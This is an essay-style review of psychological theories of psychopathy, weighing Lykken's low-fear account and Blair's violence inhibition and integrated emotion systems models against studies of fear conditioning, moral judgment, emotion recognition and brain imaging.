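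The arrest results deserve less weight than the others because Self-Centered Impulsivity did not predict arrests either, which left little effect for boldness to strengthen. More importantly, the main analysis combined boldness with a mixture of exploitation and poor self-control, not with coldness, the pairing that best describes a composed and remorseless man like Martin. The outcomes also covered antisocial conduct in general, so they could not show whether boldness changes how a callous person does harm. In a study of offenders that Patrick and colleagues cite, Fearless Dominance correlated at 0.26 with self-reported planned aggression and at a nonsignificant 0.13 with reactive aggression. Boldness might help Martin wait two weeks for his debtor without losing his nerve, but it would not explain why he is willing to break the man's arm.

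Lilienfeld later argued that what matters is the combination of boldness and interpersonal antagonism, which shows in how other people react to the psychopath. The commentary *Psychopathy as an Emergent Interpersonal Syndrome* calls this proposal intriguing but finds no convincing quantitative evidence that the two traits interact.

Lykken's own version of the idea concerned upbringing. He argued that a fearless child's pride in being good can serve the same purpose as guilt does in others. *Psychopathy and Pride* (Costello, Unterberger and colleagues, 2018) used data from 339 American adults recruited online to test the prediction that positive parenting and pride in one's achievements would steer bold people toward heroism and away from antisocial behavior. Positive parenting had neither effect. Pride strengthened the link between boldness and an inspiring style of leadership, but it had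 no such effect on heroism or antisocial behavior. The result gives Lykken's account of heroes little support, but it does not overturn Kochanska's findings, because adults' reports of their own upbringing are much weaker evidence than her observations of mothers and toddlers.

### Recent findings

*Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners* reports that bolder prisoners scored higher for antisocial behavior, even after the researchers controlled for meanness and disinhibition, whereas some other studies find boldness harmless. Boldness was not linked to affective traits such as callousness. These findings suggest that a taste for risk may get some offenders into more trouble, but not that fearlessness made them care less about other people.

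Bertoldi and colleagues began with children, which gives the low-fear theory a kind of evidence it has mostly lacked. They measured skin conductance in twins and triplets aged 9 and 10 during a countdown that ended in a loud burst of noise. The main sample had 1,082 children, and ratings at ages 14 and 15 were available for 681. Parents rated children with weaker responses as bolder, both at the time and five years later, but not as meaner or more disinhibited at either age.

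The children's later self-ratings gave a different result. Those with weaker responses to threat at 9 or 10 rated themselves as bolder and meaner at 14 or 15. They also reported more nonviolent rule-breaking, while those whose parents had originally rated them as bold reported more aggression. If weak responses to threat come before meanness, Lykken may have been partly right. But parents and children disagreed about the meanness, and the boldness scale was short and not very reliable. Boldness and meanness were almost unrelated in the self-ratings (r = 0.04) and weakly related in the parents' later ratings (r = 0.20). Weak fear could slightly raise the risk of meanness even if many mean adolescents don't have it and many kind ones do.

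### What would rescue the low-fear theory

Suppose two lifeguards are equally calm in heavy surf, but after each fails to revive a swimmer, one goes home and worries about it and the other feels nothing. Weak fear might explain why both are good at the job, but not this difference. If bold people generally have ordinary empathy, as the pooled correlations suggest, then weak fear alone cannot remove concern for others, and some further fault must produce the meanness.

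This also changes how to read the best physiological evidence for the theory. Men with high Factor 1 scores respond less to threat, but Factor 1 includes charm and grandiosity as well as callousness. In the triarchic model, boldness is tied specifically to the interpersonal traits. Bertoldi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which boldness, but not meanness, was associated with a weaker heart-rate response to unpleasant pictures. Some of the apparent link between callousness and weak fear may therefore come from the boldness in Factor 1. Boldness probably cannot explain the whole link, since the PCL-R contains few items that measure it.

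Defenders of Lykken's theory would do best to stop relying on questionnaires. Researchers could measure how readily toddlers learn to fear a signal, observe how their parents treat them, and return years later to see whether the children comfort someone who is hurt and feel guilty about harm they have caused. The theory would regain much of its support if slow fear learning predicted less concern for others among children from similar homes. If slow fear learning predicted this only in harsh homes, defenders would still need to explain what those homes failed to provide.

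Lykken's theory could also be narrowed to say that psychopaths specifically lack alarm at other people's fear and pain. This would explain why so many bold people are kind, since a lifeguard can be calm about the waves and still be shaken by a swimmer's scream. But this sensitivity to others is a social drive, and Lykken meant to explain psychopathy without one.

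## The violence inhibition mechanism: how others' distress stops aggression

In the early 1990s, James Blair proposed that psychopaths lack a built-in response to other people's distress. Like Lykken, he thought children acquire a conscience by learning to associate harmful acts with something unpleasant. But for Blair the unpleasant thing is the victim's fear or sadness rather than a parent's anger, so his theory depends on a social drive.

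### Submission in animals and pity in people

Blair took the idea from ethology, the study of animal behavior. In various social species, an animal losing a fight can make a submissive gesture, and its attacker then often stops. In *Human Ethology Bulletin* (2011), Johan van der Dennen reviews the long dispute over whether humans have a similar inhibition. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, thought that strong inhibitions evolve in species that can kill quickly. He argued that early humans had little need for one because they had no fangs or claws, so a person under attack usually had time to flee or beg for mercy. Weapons later made killing quick, and long-range weapons also hid the signals that might have stopped the killer.

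Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, another ethologist, believed humans do have an innate inhibition against killing. He thought people experience it as pity and that the same signals evoke it in every culture. Vogel, a critic who drew on studies of monkeys and apes, replied that no primate has ever had such an inhibition. Males fighting over females often injure and sometimes kill each other, and many primates treat sick or injured members of their own species cruelly. But as van der Dennen points out, Vogel was mainly denying that an inhibition protects every member of the species equally. Vogel's evidence is compatible with one that protects familiar individuals more than strangers.

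Evidence from soldiers is suggestive at best. After the Battle of Gettysburg, 27,574 abandoned muskets lay on the field, and more than 90% were loaded. Some writers conclude that many men could not bring themselves to fire at people they could see. But a terrified man might also drop a loaded musket and run, and van der Dennen accepts that other explanations are possible.

Blair's theory requires that most people find the sight or sound of someone in distress unpleasant, at least at close range, but it does not require a general inhibition against killing.

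### From a victim's tears to a conscience

Suppose the four-year-old hits her brother again, but this time her father is out. Her brother looks frightened and starts to cry. According to Blair's 1995 model, summarized in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (Blair, Marsh and colleagues, 2006), her brother's expression activates a violence inhibition mechanism in her brain. Her physiological arousal increases, her attention turns to him, and a threat response in the brainstem usually makes her freeze, which interrupts the attack.

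This state is unpleasant, and she comes to associate it with the blow, as she did with her father's shouting. Eventually the mere thought of hitting him activates the mechanism, so she dislikes the idea of making him cry as well as the crying itself.

The mechanism responds to distress whether or not there is a fight. The girl can therefore learn from watching one child hurt another, and her brother's crying also bothers her when he falls off a swing. On Blair's theory, but not Lykken's, she then has a reason to comfort him, because that would end her own discomfort. But she could also end it by walking away, and the mechanism alone does not determine which she will do.

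Blair argues that children learn this lesson better from victims' distress than from parents' punishment. A smack rarely comes straight after the offense, and it comes only if someone willing to hit the child is around. The parent's presence therefore predicts a smack better than the act does, so the child may learn to fear her father rather than the act. Victims, however, show distress almost every time the act harms them. Blair and Morton, in *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), add that moral learning works best when children see and attend to victims, and that much of this learning happens with teachers and other children. They also claim that no evidence shows punishment teaches morality. That seems too strong, since Kochanska later found signs that a little fear helps some children.

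The theory also suggests why affectionate parents might have had little influence on Martin. Parenting that encourages empathy reduces the risk of antisocial behavior in most children, but in a 1997 study by Wootton and colleagues, which Blair cites, it made no such difference in children with the emotional problems of psychopathy. A mother who says "look how sad he is" relies on the child finding another person's sadness unpleasant. The fearless children in Kochanska's studies did benefit from a warm relationship, so callous children may lack something other than fear.

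In Byrnes's terms, the essential drive is innate and marks other people's distress as bad, and through it people learn the desire not to hurt others. This drive is the negative half of what Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, the reward or punishment a person gets from someone else's apparent pleasure or displeasure.

If Martin lacked this drive, breaking a man's arm would be just another way to collect a debt, which he would choose when it seemed likely to work and he had no better option. In *The Psychopath* (2005), a review of a book by Blair and two colleagues, the philosopher Neil Levy describes Blair's view that psychopaths turn to planned violence when they lack more acceptable means of getting what they want. On this view, their intelligence and social position affect how violent they are. The blow in the bar is harder to explain, because a faulty mechanism might account for Martin's failure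 to stop once the stranger was hurt, but not for his rage over a spilled drink.

### Hitting someone and talking in class

Blair tested his theory by asking people about right and wrong. From about age three, children distinguish moral transgressions, which harm someone, from conventional ones, which only break a social rule. They usually judge hitting a classmate to be worse than talking in class, and they explain that hitting makes the victim suffer while talking breaks a rule. The difference is clearest when they imagine that the teacher has no rule against either act. Most children say that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

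The psychologist Judith Smetana used a nonsense word to show that whether people see an act as a moral transgression depends heavily on whether it has a victim. Participants treated "dool" as a moral transgression when they heard that someone had done it and made another person cry, but as a conventional one when they heard that the teacher had told off whoever did it.

Blair reasoned that people learn this distinction through their aversion to victims' distress. Someone without that aversion should see both hitting and talking only as breaches of a rule, and should judge both acceptable if the rule were removed. He compared ten psychopathic inmates with ten others, describing transgressions of each kind and asking whether the act was acceptable, how bad it was, why, and whether it would be acceptable without a rule against it.

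The psychopathic inmates did fail to distinguish the two kinds, but in the opposite direction from what Blair expected. They tended to say that talking in class would still be wrong without a rule against it, rather than that hitting would be fine. According to Levy (2013) in *Psychopaths and blame*, Blair thought they were taking every rule seriously to look reformed and improve their chances of release.

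The other inmates also had reason to look reformed, but they distinguished moral from conventional rules. Blair's explanation therefore works only if the psychopathic men could not tell which rules an ordinary person would relax and so, to be safe, condemned every violation. That explanation is possible, but he suggested it after seeing the result. Levy notes that the same answers could mean that psychopaths regard all rules as moral.

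Later results were also mixed. Blair reports that children with psychopathic tendencies, like the adults, are least likely to make the distinction when the rules are removed. But other researchers have found similar difficulties among antisocial children in general, so the failure may not be specific to callousness. Levy describes a partial replication using the youth version of the PCL-R. High-scoring participants knew which transgressions people call moral but could not reliably use the test of whether an authority could permit a transgression.

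### Removing the reason to look good

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version of the test in which condemning everything would not help. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to identify that half. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did, although IQ and some narrower psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

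Levy objects that the new format made the task easier, because participants knew how many acts belonged in each category. The new test also asked what most people would think, whereas Blair had asked what the inmates themselves thought. An anthropologist can correctly list a society's taboos without believing in them. Levy adds that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the answers, which makes sense if the task was to work out how other people use moral words.

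He also points out that offenders with more of the affective traits, such as lack of remorse and empathy, did worse. Blair's theory predicts this link, but it was one of several possible links between performance and parts of the checklist, so it needs replication.

Asking people what they think and what society thinks may not fully separate feeling from knowledge. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

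Knowledge of right and wrong is a poor test of Blair's central claim. Martin could have learned which acts people condemn from school, television and court, even if no victim's distress had ever troubled him. A normal score would not show that he cares about victims, and a low one could have many causes. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* cites brain scans consistent with this distinction between knowing and caring. While making moral judgments, people low in psychopathy relied more on emotional processes centered on the amygdala, whereas people high in psychopathy relied more on frontal regions involved in abstract reasoning.

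### Dilemmas, accidents and frightened victims

Other tests of moral judgment show only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would kill five others. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with choosing to sacrifice one person for the greater number. Other studies measured the reasons people give, such as self-interest, the law or general principles, when deciding if a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Psychopathy correlated at 0.10 with less developed reasoning.

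Marshall and colleagues find at best modest support for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles. Responses to moral dilemmas are also hard to interpret. In the footbridge dilemma, a person may choose to push a man to his death to save five others because harming him is not very unpleasant, or because five lives outweigh one. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that offenders' total scores on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) were not meaningfully related to their decisions, but that separate parts of the checklist were related to them in different ways.

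Studies that ask people which moral considerations matter to them support Blair's theory somewhat more. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders about five areas of morality. Those with higher psychopathy scores cared less about preventing harm and about fairness, but had normal or nearly normal concern for authority, loyalty and purity. This is roughly what we would expect if they had learned society's rules without the aversion to others' distress. The pattern is not firmly established, though, because another study that Marshall and colleagues cite found less concern in all five areas.

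Most of these tests cover physical harm, and people can know that injuring someone is forbidden without responding to the victim's fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* therefore tested judgments about fear and physical harm separately. Psychopathy affected judgments about causing fear. This result fits Blair's theory better than a general failure of moral judgment would.

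Judgments about accidents are another way to isolate the response to a victim. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 others to judge cases in which someone hurts another person by mistake. The psychopathic offenders found these accidents more permissible than the others did. Because the person who causes an accident means no harm, condemnation must come largely from a reaction to the injury, and that reaction may be weaker in psychopaths. However, the groups were small, and forgiving an accident is not obviously a moral failing.

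### Bodily responses to distress

Measuring people's bodily responses to a victim does not rely on what they know or are willing to admit. In 1997, Blair and colleagues measured skin conductance while psychopathic and non-psychopathic inmates looked at pictures. The psychopathic men responded less to pictures of people in distress, but the groups did not differ in their responses to threatening pictures. Blair cites a 1979 study by Aniskiewicz that also found reduced bodily responses to distress.

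Lykken's theory predicts weak responses to both distress and threat, so if the contrast between them held up, the fault would be in a social drive rather than in fear generally. But a single small study cannot outweigh the other evidence of weak responses to threat, including the startle results. A small rise in skin conductance at a crying face could also reflect boredom.

Psychopaths' weak response to distress does not seem to come from an inability to work out what other people think. Blair and Morton report that psychopaths do well on complex tests of this ability, known as theory of mind, even though their bodies do not respond to distress cues. By contrast, autism impairs theory of mind, yet Blair and colleagues report that children with autism pass the moral/conventional test. Being troubled by another child's crying may therefore not require much understanding of what that child is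 thinking.

### Recognizing fear in faces and voices

Many more studies have tested whether psychopathic people can recognize emotional expressions, usually by asking them to name the emotion in a photograph. In 2008, Abigail Marsh and Blair pooled 20 studies of antisocial groups and found that these groups had particular trouble recognizing fearful faces. The general difficulty of recognizing fear could not by itself explain this result. The finding fits the theory, although antisocial people are not necessarily psychopathic.

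One review that focused on psychopathy, *Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012), pooled 29 experiments with 1,376 participants, covering six emotions in faces and voices. It found deficits beyond fear and sadness. A fault confined to a mechanism for distress would not explain trouble recognizing other emotions.

The size of the deficit may also depend on how people have to answer. In *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths*, Wilson, Juodis and Porter (2011) pooled 22 studies with 1,387 participants and found larger deficits for some emotions when participants had to respond in words, so part of the problem may be in naming emotions rather than seeing them. Some studies find no deficit. Glass and Newman (2006) compared 50 male prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R with 61 who scored 20 or less, and the two groups recognized emotions equally well.

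Levy adds, in a review of Blair's book, that psychopaths have no difficulty judging emotions from photographs that show only the eyes. Perhaps they recognize fear when they look at the eyes but often don't look, which would make the problem partly one of attention.

None of these tests measures whether people find others' distress unpleasant. The girl can stop hitting her brother before she can name his expression, and Martin could name it correctly and carry on. Poor recognition would help explain why some people miss signs of distress, but good recognition would not rule out Blair's theory. The 1997 pictures of distress tested the theory more directly than the naming tasks did, but there is much less evidence of that kind.

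### Earthquakes, splinters and the mental maze

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in 2002 that an aversion to distress does not by itself amount to a judgment that something is wrong. Blair and colleagues repeat his example of a natural disaster. An earthquake that injures hundreds of people causes great distress, and most of us think it is bad, but we do not think it has done anything wrong. If the mechanism only makes things associated with distress seem bad, it cannot explain why we judge an assault differently from an earthquake.

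Nichols also objected that the theory had no account of conventional rules, although Blair had tested it by asking about them. Blair and colleagues later proposed a separate system that responds to other people's anger. On this account, talking in class seems wrong because we expect it to anger the teacher, and it stops seeming wrong once she allows it. This explains why conventional rules depend on authority, but it makes the inmates' original answers more puzzling. If psychopaths could anticipate anger but did not mind distress, they should have said that hitting was acceptable with the teacher's permission. To explain why they didn't, the theory still depends on the claim that they were trying to look good.

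Nichols's objection weakens Blair's theory of moral judgment more than his theory of concern. A person could hate to see others suffer, and try hard to avoid hurting them, without any clear idea of wrongness. An innate aversion to distress could therefore be essential to concern, but it would still need help from other faculties. A father pulling a splinter out of his daughter's finger has to continue despite her crying because he knows he is helping her. A man who minds only the distress he can see has little reason to worry about a victim he will never meet.

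The results that troubled Blair most came from experiments with no victim, including Lykken's maze and Hare's countdown. Other such experiments found that psychopaths continue a pattern of behavior after it stops bringing rewards. A mechanism that responds only to other people's distress cannot explain these results. Levy reports that by 2005 Blair and his colleagues were ready to abandon their original model for this reason.

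Blair proposed that psychopaths have a broad fault in emotional learning, centered on the amygdala, that would weaken the effect of both an electric shock and a victim's tears. A defender of the violence inhibition model could instead suppose that they have a second, unrelated fault in learning from shocks and lost rewards, but then it would be a coincidence that the two faults so often occur together.

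## Integrated emotion systems: learning which actions are bad

In 2005 Blair replaced the violence inhibition mechanism with a broader model he called integrated emotion systems. His paper that year, *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, compared four existing theories, including his own, with the evidence on psychopathy and with what neuroscientists had learned about attention and emotion in general.

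Blair's first model could not explain psychopathic people's weak fear of shocks, and it also cannot explain how they respond to emotional words. When people have to decide whether a string of letters is a real word, most recognize an emotional word such as "murder" faster than a neutral one. In his account of how psychopathy develops, Blair cites studies in which psychopathic people showed no such difference. The task involves neither victims nor pain, so a mechanism that responds to crying faces cannot explain this result, but a fault in learning the emotional value of things might, because a word gets its emotional force from what it is associated with.

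### From a bad outcome to a decision

On the new model, the four-year-old learns about hitting in much the same way as she learns about a hot stove. *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) describes the steps. The child's temporal cortex represents what she sees or is thinking of doing. When she hits her brother and he cries, her amygdala links the idea of hitting to that unpleasant outcome. The next time she thinks of hitting him, the amygdala passes an expectation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region at the front of the brain, low and near the midline. The vmPFC represents how good or bad the outcome is likely to be, and other systems use that information to choose what she does. The amygdala also sends signals back to the temporal cortex, which helps emotionally important things, such as a frightened face, catch her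 attention.

A victim's distress is now one of several punishers that can train the same system, along with a burned finger, a lost toy or a father's shouting. Blair still thinks distress is the most effective of these for learning not to harm people, so the essential component is the learning that ties a victim's distress to the act that caused it. Without that link, a child could dislike the sound of crying and still feel no reluctance to hit.

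In Byrnes's terms, the girl still needs the innate social drive that Blair's first theory required, but she also needs a working learning system. That system isn't specific to social learning, so a fault in it would affect what she learns about stoves as well as brothers.

The model also covers more of Martin's violence. He could plan to break a man's arm because the thought of doing it came with no expectation of anything bad. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, a 2024 review by Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, describes how Blair explained reactive aggression. A person with a faulty vmPFC is slow to change a response that has stopped working (response reversal), so he fails more often, and the frustration makes him aggressive. This might explain why a man kicks a broken vending machine, but it is less convincing for the blow in the bar, where Martin had no failing strategy to change.

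Blair also suggests that some moral reactions might survive in psychopathy because other people's disgust and anger seem to act on different brain regions, which may work normally. Martin could then share other people's disgust at certain sexual acts, and know which remarks will annoy a guard, without minding when he hurts people. When Blair wrote, researchers had not tested whether moral reactions based on disgust are intact. He also concedes that the new model does not answer Nichols's objection about moral judgment.

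### Slow learning and weak aversion

Researchers who study learning from reward and punishment often use a simple rule to describe how such expectations grow:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is how good or bad the person expects an act to be, and r is how good or bad the outcome feels this time. The prediction error is r − V, and the learning rate, α, is the fraction of that error added to V. Blair's model uses a different rule, which strengthens connections between brain cells that are active together, but the rule here makes it easier to see what could go wrong.

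Suppose her brother's crying feels like −10 to the girl, her learning rate is 0.3, and at first she expects nothing bad, so V is 0. After one blow, V falls by 0.3 × 10, to −3. The next time, the crying is 7 points worse than she expected, so V falls by another 2.1, to −5.1. After five blows it is −8.3, and further blows change it little because she already expects most of what will happen.

Two boys each differ from the girl in one way. Ben finds crying as unpleasant as she does, but his learning rate is only 0.05. Tom learns as fast as she does, but he finds crying less unpleasant, at only −3.

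| Blows followed by crying | The girl (r = −10, α = 0.3) | Ben (r = −10, α = 0.05) | Tom (r = −3, α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −8.3 | −2.3 | −2.5 |
| 10 | −9.7 | −4.0 | −2.9 |
| 50 | −10.0 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

After five blows, Ben and Tom look almost the same. After fifty, Ben has nearly caught up with the girl, while Tom has stayed at −3. Tom has nothing more to learn, because −3 is how bad crying feels to him.

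The difference matters when hitting is rewarded. If each blow also wins a toy worth 5, a child will keep hitting until V falls below −5. The girl stops after two blows, Ben stops after 14, and Tom never stops.

Martin is thirty-six and has had many chances to learn what his violence does to people. If he were just a slow learner like Ben, he should have caught up long ago, unless his learning rate were close to zero or what he learned faded between assaults. Callousness that lasts into middle age therefore seems more likely to come from weak aversion than from slow learning.

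Responses to distress support the same conclusion. Ben is as upset as the girl each time his brother cries, and his only difficulty is applying the lesson later. But the psychopathic men in Blair's small 1997 experiment responded weakly to pictures of distress. That suggests the distress felt less bad to begin with, although people may partly learn to find sad faces upsetting.

Blair listed three possible faults in the amygdala without choosing among them: it might receive weak signals about unpleasant events, its cells might respond too little to them, or the connections between cells might not strengthen as they should. Weak signals would produce a child like Tom, and connections that failed to strengthen would produce a child like Ben. Cells that responded too little could produce a mix of the two. Blair thought researchers were unlikely to distinguish these faults soon, because all three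 would impair learning in similar ways.

Oba and colleagues used a version of this rule that can separate slow learning from weak aversion. In their first experiment, students with strong and weak psychopathic traits learned from losses at almost the same rate (0.16 and 0.15), and outcomes seemed to affect both groups equally. The only clear difference was that students with strong traits learned more slowly from avoided losses (0.33 against 0.49). In the second experiment, that difference appeared only among students with few impulsive traits.

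These results support neither explanation strongly. The study's best model used a single number for the impact of both gains and losses, so it could not have identified someone who feels losses weakly and gains normally. The loss was also only ten yen, so the results may not apply well to how people learn from someone else's tears.

### Eight numbers on a screen

The best-known test of the new model is a game used in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004). The players were 19 psychopathic people and 21 others, classified by their PCL-R scores. On each trial, one of eight numbers appeared on a screen, and the participant could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number appeared ten times, for a total of 80 trials.

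The psychopathic group pressed for losing numbers more often than the comparison group did. Both groups responded to the size of the rewards, but only the comparison group responded to the size of the losses. Psychopathic participants were not reliably better at avoiding a number that lost them 2,000 points than one that lost them a single point.

This is roughly what Blair's model predicts if the fault mainly affects learning from punishment. But ten appearances of each number are too few to distinguish slow learning from weak aversion. After ten losses, Ben would expect −4.0 and Tom −2.9, and each would have fewer than ten losses to learn from if he sometimes left the number alone.

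Neither fault easily explains why the size of the loss made no difference. Ben and Tom both come to expect worse from a large loss than from a small one, so their expectations would have to be weak enough for chance to outweigh them. Alternatively, the psychopathic participants may have responded to the size of the losses, but too weakly for a study of 19 people to detect. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ.

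The 2004 result looks less secure because a later study did not reproduce its most distinctive part. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* used the same point values and number of trials, but found that the size of a loss had no effect on errors. The study is not a strong refutation, since it had only 17 psychopathic offenders and used a PCL-R threshold of 25.

The contrast between reward and punishment is also doubtful. By 2007, Blair was citing evidence that psychopathic people make worse decisions about both.

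A person can also feel a punishment fully, learn quickly, and still blame the wrong thing for it. The girl might link the crying to her brother rather than to the blow, and start avoiding him. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019) concluded from experiments with rats that animals ignore punishment because they fail to detect that their own action causes it. The experiments ruled out weak aversion and an overpowering attraction to reward as explanations.

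Findings from rats that ignore punishment may not apply to psychopathic people, who often do know what leads to what. Rothemund et al. (2012) point out that Blair's model predicts a weak emotional response but intact knowledge of which event follows which. The psychopathic men in Birbaumer's conditioning study fit that description, because they could say which face came before the pain. But the researchers controlled the face, and noticing that a face predicts pain is different from noticing that one's own action causes it. Only the second kind of knowledge would give a child a reason to stop hitting.

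### Deficit or different setting

Most of these researchers describe their results as deficits or impairments. Byrnes objects that these words assume something is broken. A swimmer who barely minds cold water does not have a deficit in learning to avoid lakes. Psychopathic people may likewise differ from others in degree, finding many things less unpleasant. Tom, for example, doesn't much mind crying, and his learning, which works perfectly, reflects that.

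Byrnes also doubts that everyone in the 2004 game was only trying to win points. Some participants may have been willing to lose a few for the fun of pressing the key. In a game where large gains required frequent small losses, someone who hardly minded losing might do better than everyone else.

His objection matters because the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Extra practice should help a person who learns slowly but not one who has already learned how little the punishment bothers him. Researchers could test this by running the game for hundreds of trials instead of 80. If the psychopathic participants eventually made no more errors than anyone else, slow learning would be the better explanation.

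However, a single level of sensitivity to all punishments would probably not be enough. Schmauk's psychopathic prisoners avoided errors normally when errors lost them money, but not when errors brought a shock. In the 2004 game, the psychopathic participants did badly when they stood to lose points. Perhaps money mattered to Schmauk's prisoners and points did not matter much to Blair's participants. If so, sensitivity to each kind of outcome has to be measured separately, and a person's sensitivity to other people's distress might have little to do with his sensitivity to shocks.

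The same distinction affects treatment. Blair suggested combining a drug that makes the amygdala respond more strongly with therapy that teaches patients to associate hurting people with an emotional response to the victim's distress. Under the simple rule, the drug would make the victim's distress feel worse to the patient, and the therapy would provide the repetitions. Therapy alone might help Ben, but Tom would need the drug too. Blair offered this only as a hypothesis, at a time when most clinicians considered psychopathy untreatable.

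### Two parts of the amygdala

In 2012 Caroline Moul, Simon Killcross and Mark Dadds argued that calling the amygdala weak was too crude, because it is a cluster of structures that do different things. (Killcross also worked on the rat study.) According to their differential amygdala activation model, the basolateral part is underactive in psychopathy, while the central part has normal or above-average activity.

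The basolateral part of the amygdala helps a person learn which outcome follows from an action, and revise what they learned when things change. It also helps direct attention to informative details, such as the eyes in a frightened face. The central part produces more general reactions, including freezing and sweating. Blair had already made a similar distinction, attributing fear conditioning especially to the central part and learning which responses to make or withhold especially to the basolateral part.

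On Moul's model, Martin could feel alarm and excitement and still fail to connect a particular man's pain with what Martin had done to him. The ability to learn the specific consequences of an act would be essential to concern for others, much as in Blair's theory, but the general capacity for alarm would not. Attention also has a role in the model, since a child who doesn't look at a victim's eyes gets less of the information he needs to learn those consequences.

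The evidence on fear conditioning fits the model poorly. If the central part works normally, psychopathic people should learn to sweat at a signal for pain much as others do, but in many studies they don't. A defender can reply that information usually reaches the central part through the basolateral part, so a fault in the basolateral part would weaken the central part's output. This is anatomically reasonable, but it makes the two-part model harder to distinguish from Blair's simpler one. The parts are also so small and close together that they are hard to separate on ordinary brain scans.

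### What brain scans have found

Blair's argument about the brain began with evidence from brain injuries. Patients with amygdala damage show weak fear conditioning, a weak startle response to threat and trouble recognizing fearful faces. Patients with vmPFC damage do badly at response reversal and gambling tasks. Psychopathic people have similar problems, so Blair inferred that the same regions work poorly in them.

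He did not claim that the resemblance was complete. Psychopathic people have no known injury to these regions, and they do well at some tasks that seem to need the amygdala, such as judging what someone feels from the eyes alone. He also pointed out that an underactive vmPFC might be healthy but receive too little information from the amygdala. To show a separate fault in the vmPFC, researchers would have to find unusual activity there during a task that does not involve the amygdala.

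Later brain scans have given even the basic claim little support. Deming and colleagues reviewed 101 studies of psychopathy and the middle of the frontal cortex in adults. Of the 1,573 statistical tests in those studies, 85.4% found no significant relationship, as did 89.2% of the 455 tests of vmPFC activity.

The evidence for the amygdala's role is not much stronger. The review cites a 2022 review in which at least 76.5% of tests of amygdala activity and volume found nothing significant. In 2021, Jalava and colleagues found that 64.1% of tests relating psychopathy to brain structure were also null. They also found that theoretical papers and reviews had greatly under-reported null results, which helps explain why the theory looked better supported than it was.

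Counting null results can be misleading, because small studies usually miss small effects. Among the vmPFC activity studies, the smallest third averaged 22 participants, and 93.6% of their tests were null. The largest third averaged 123 participants, and 81.7% of their tests were null. Larger studies should have fewer null results if some of the relationships are real, and reliable answers may require hundreds or thousands of participants.

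But the findings still conflicted in studies with larger samples. Of the larger studies that tested total psychopathy scores, a quarter found reduced vmPFC activity and a fifth found increased activity. The significant results were also scattered across the brain. Of 14 points where activity was lower in people with more psychopathy, only four lay mostly within the vmPFC.

If psychopathy were unrelated to vmPFC activity, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, split evenly between reduced and increased activity. For total psychopathy scores, 7% of the tests showed less activity and 3% showed more. This is a slight excess in the direction Blair predicted, but more than half of the tests showing less activity came from two studies.

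Fear conditioning is the most relevant task for a theory of emotional learning. The review includes six studies that measured vmPFC activity during some form of fear conditioning, with 14 tests in total. Only one test, from Birbaumer's very small study, found reduced activity.

Tasks that ask people to empathize look more promising. Over a third of the studies that used them found less vmPFC activity in people with higher total scores. However, Deming and colleagues warn that only ten studies used these tasks, that their methods were very different, and that three of those with significant results came from one research group and probably shared participants.

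Deming and colleagues suggest that psychopathy may have no consistent neural profile. People reach the PCL-R threshold in different ways, so a psychopathic group may include people with several different neural profiles. They recommend studying communication between large brain networks, an approach that would retain little of the original claim about two regions.

These results count against Blair's claims about where the fault lies in the brain more than against his account of learning. Martin might learn too little from other people's distress even if no scanner could locate the fault, or if its location varied from person to person. But without support from brain research, the theory now depends on evidence about how psychopathic people behave.

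### When there is nothing to gain

An older experiment challenges any theory based on weak learning from punishment. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (1986), Newman and Kosson tested 60 prisoners on a game in which they had to learn when to press a button. Some prisoners could win money as well as lose it, and in this group the psychopathic prisoners pressed more often than the others when they should have held back. In the group that could only lose money, the psychopathic prisoners did as well as the others.

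Weak aversion can explain why the psychopathic prisoners did badly in only one version. If they could not learn from punishment at all, they should have done badly in both. Tom expects −3 from hitting his brother, which is enough to stop him when he gains nothing by it, but not when he can win a toy worth 5. Similarly, the prisoners may have felt each loss weakly and still avoided losses when there was no competing reward.

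Newman argued that the prospect of a reward takes up so much of a psychopathic person's attention that he does not register the punishment. Both explanations predict the pattern of errors in the 1986 experiment. But if the reward stays on offer and something makes the person stop and attend to the penalty, Newman would expect much of the problem to disappear. Under the other explanation, Tom would still want the toy more, however long he looked at his crying brother.

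## Response modulation and the attention bottleneck

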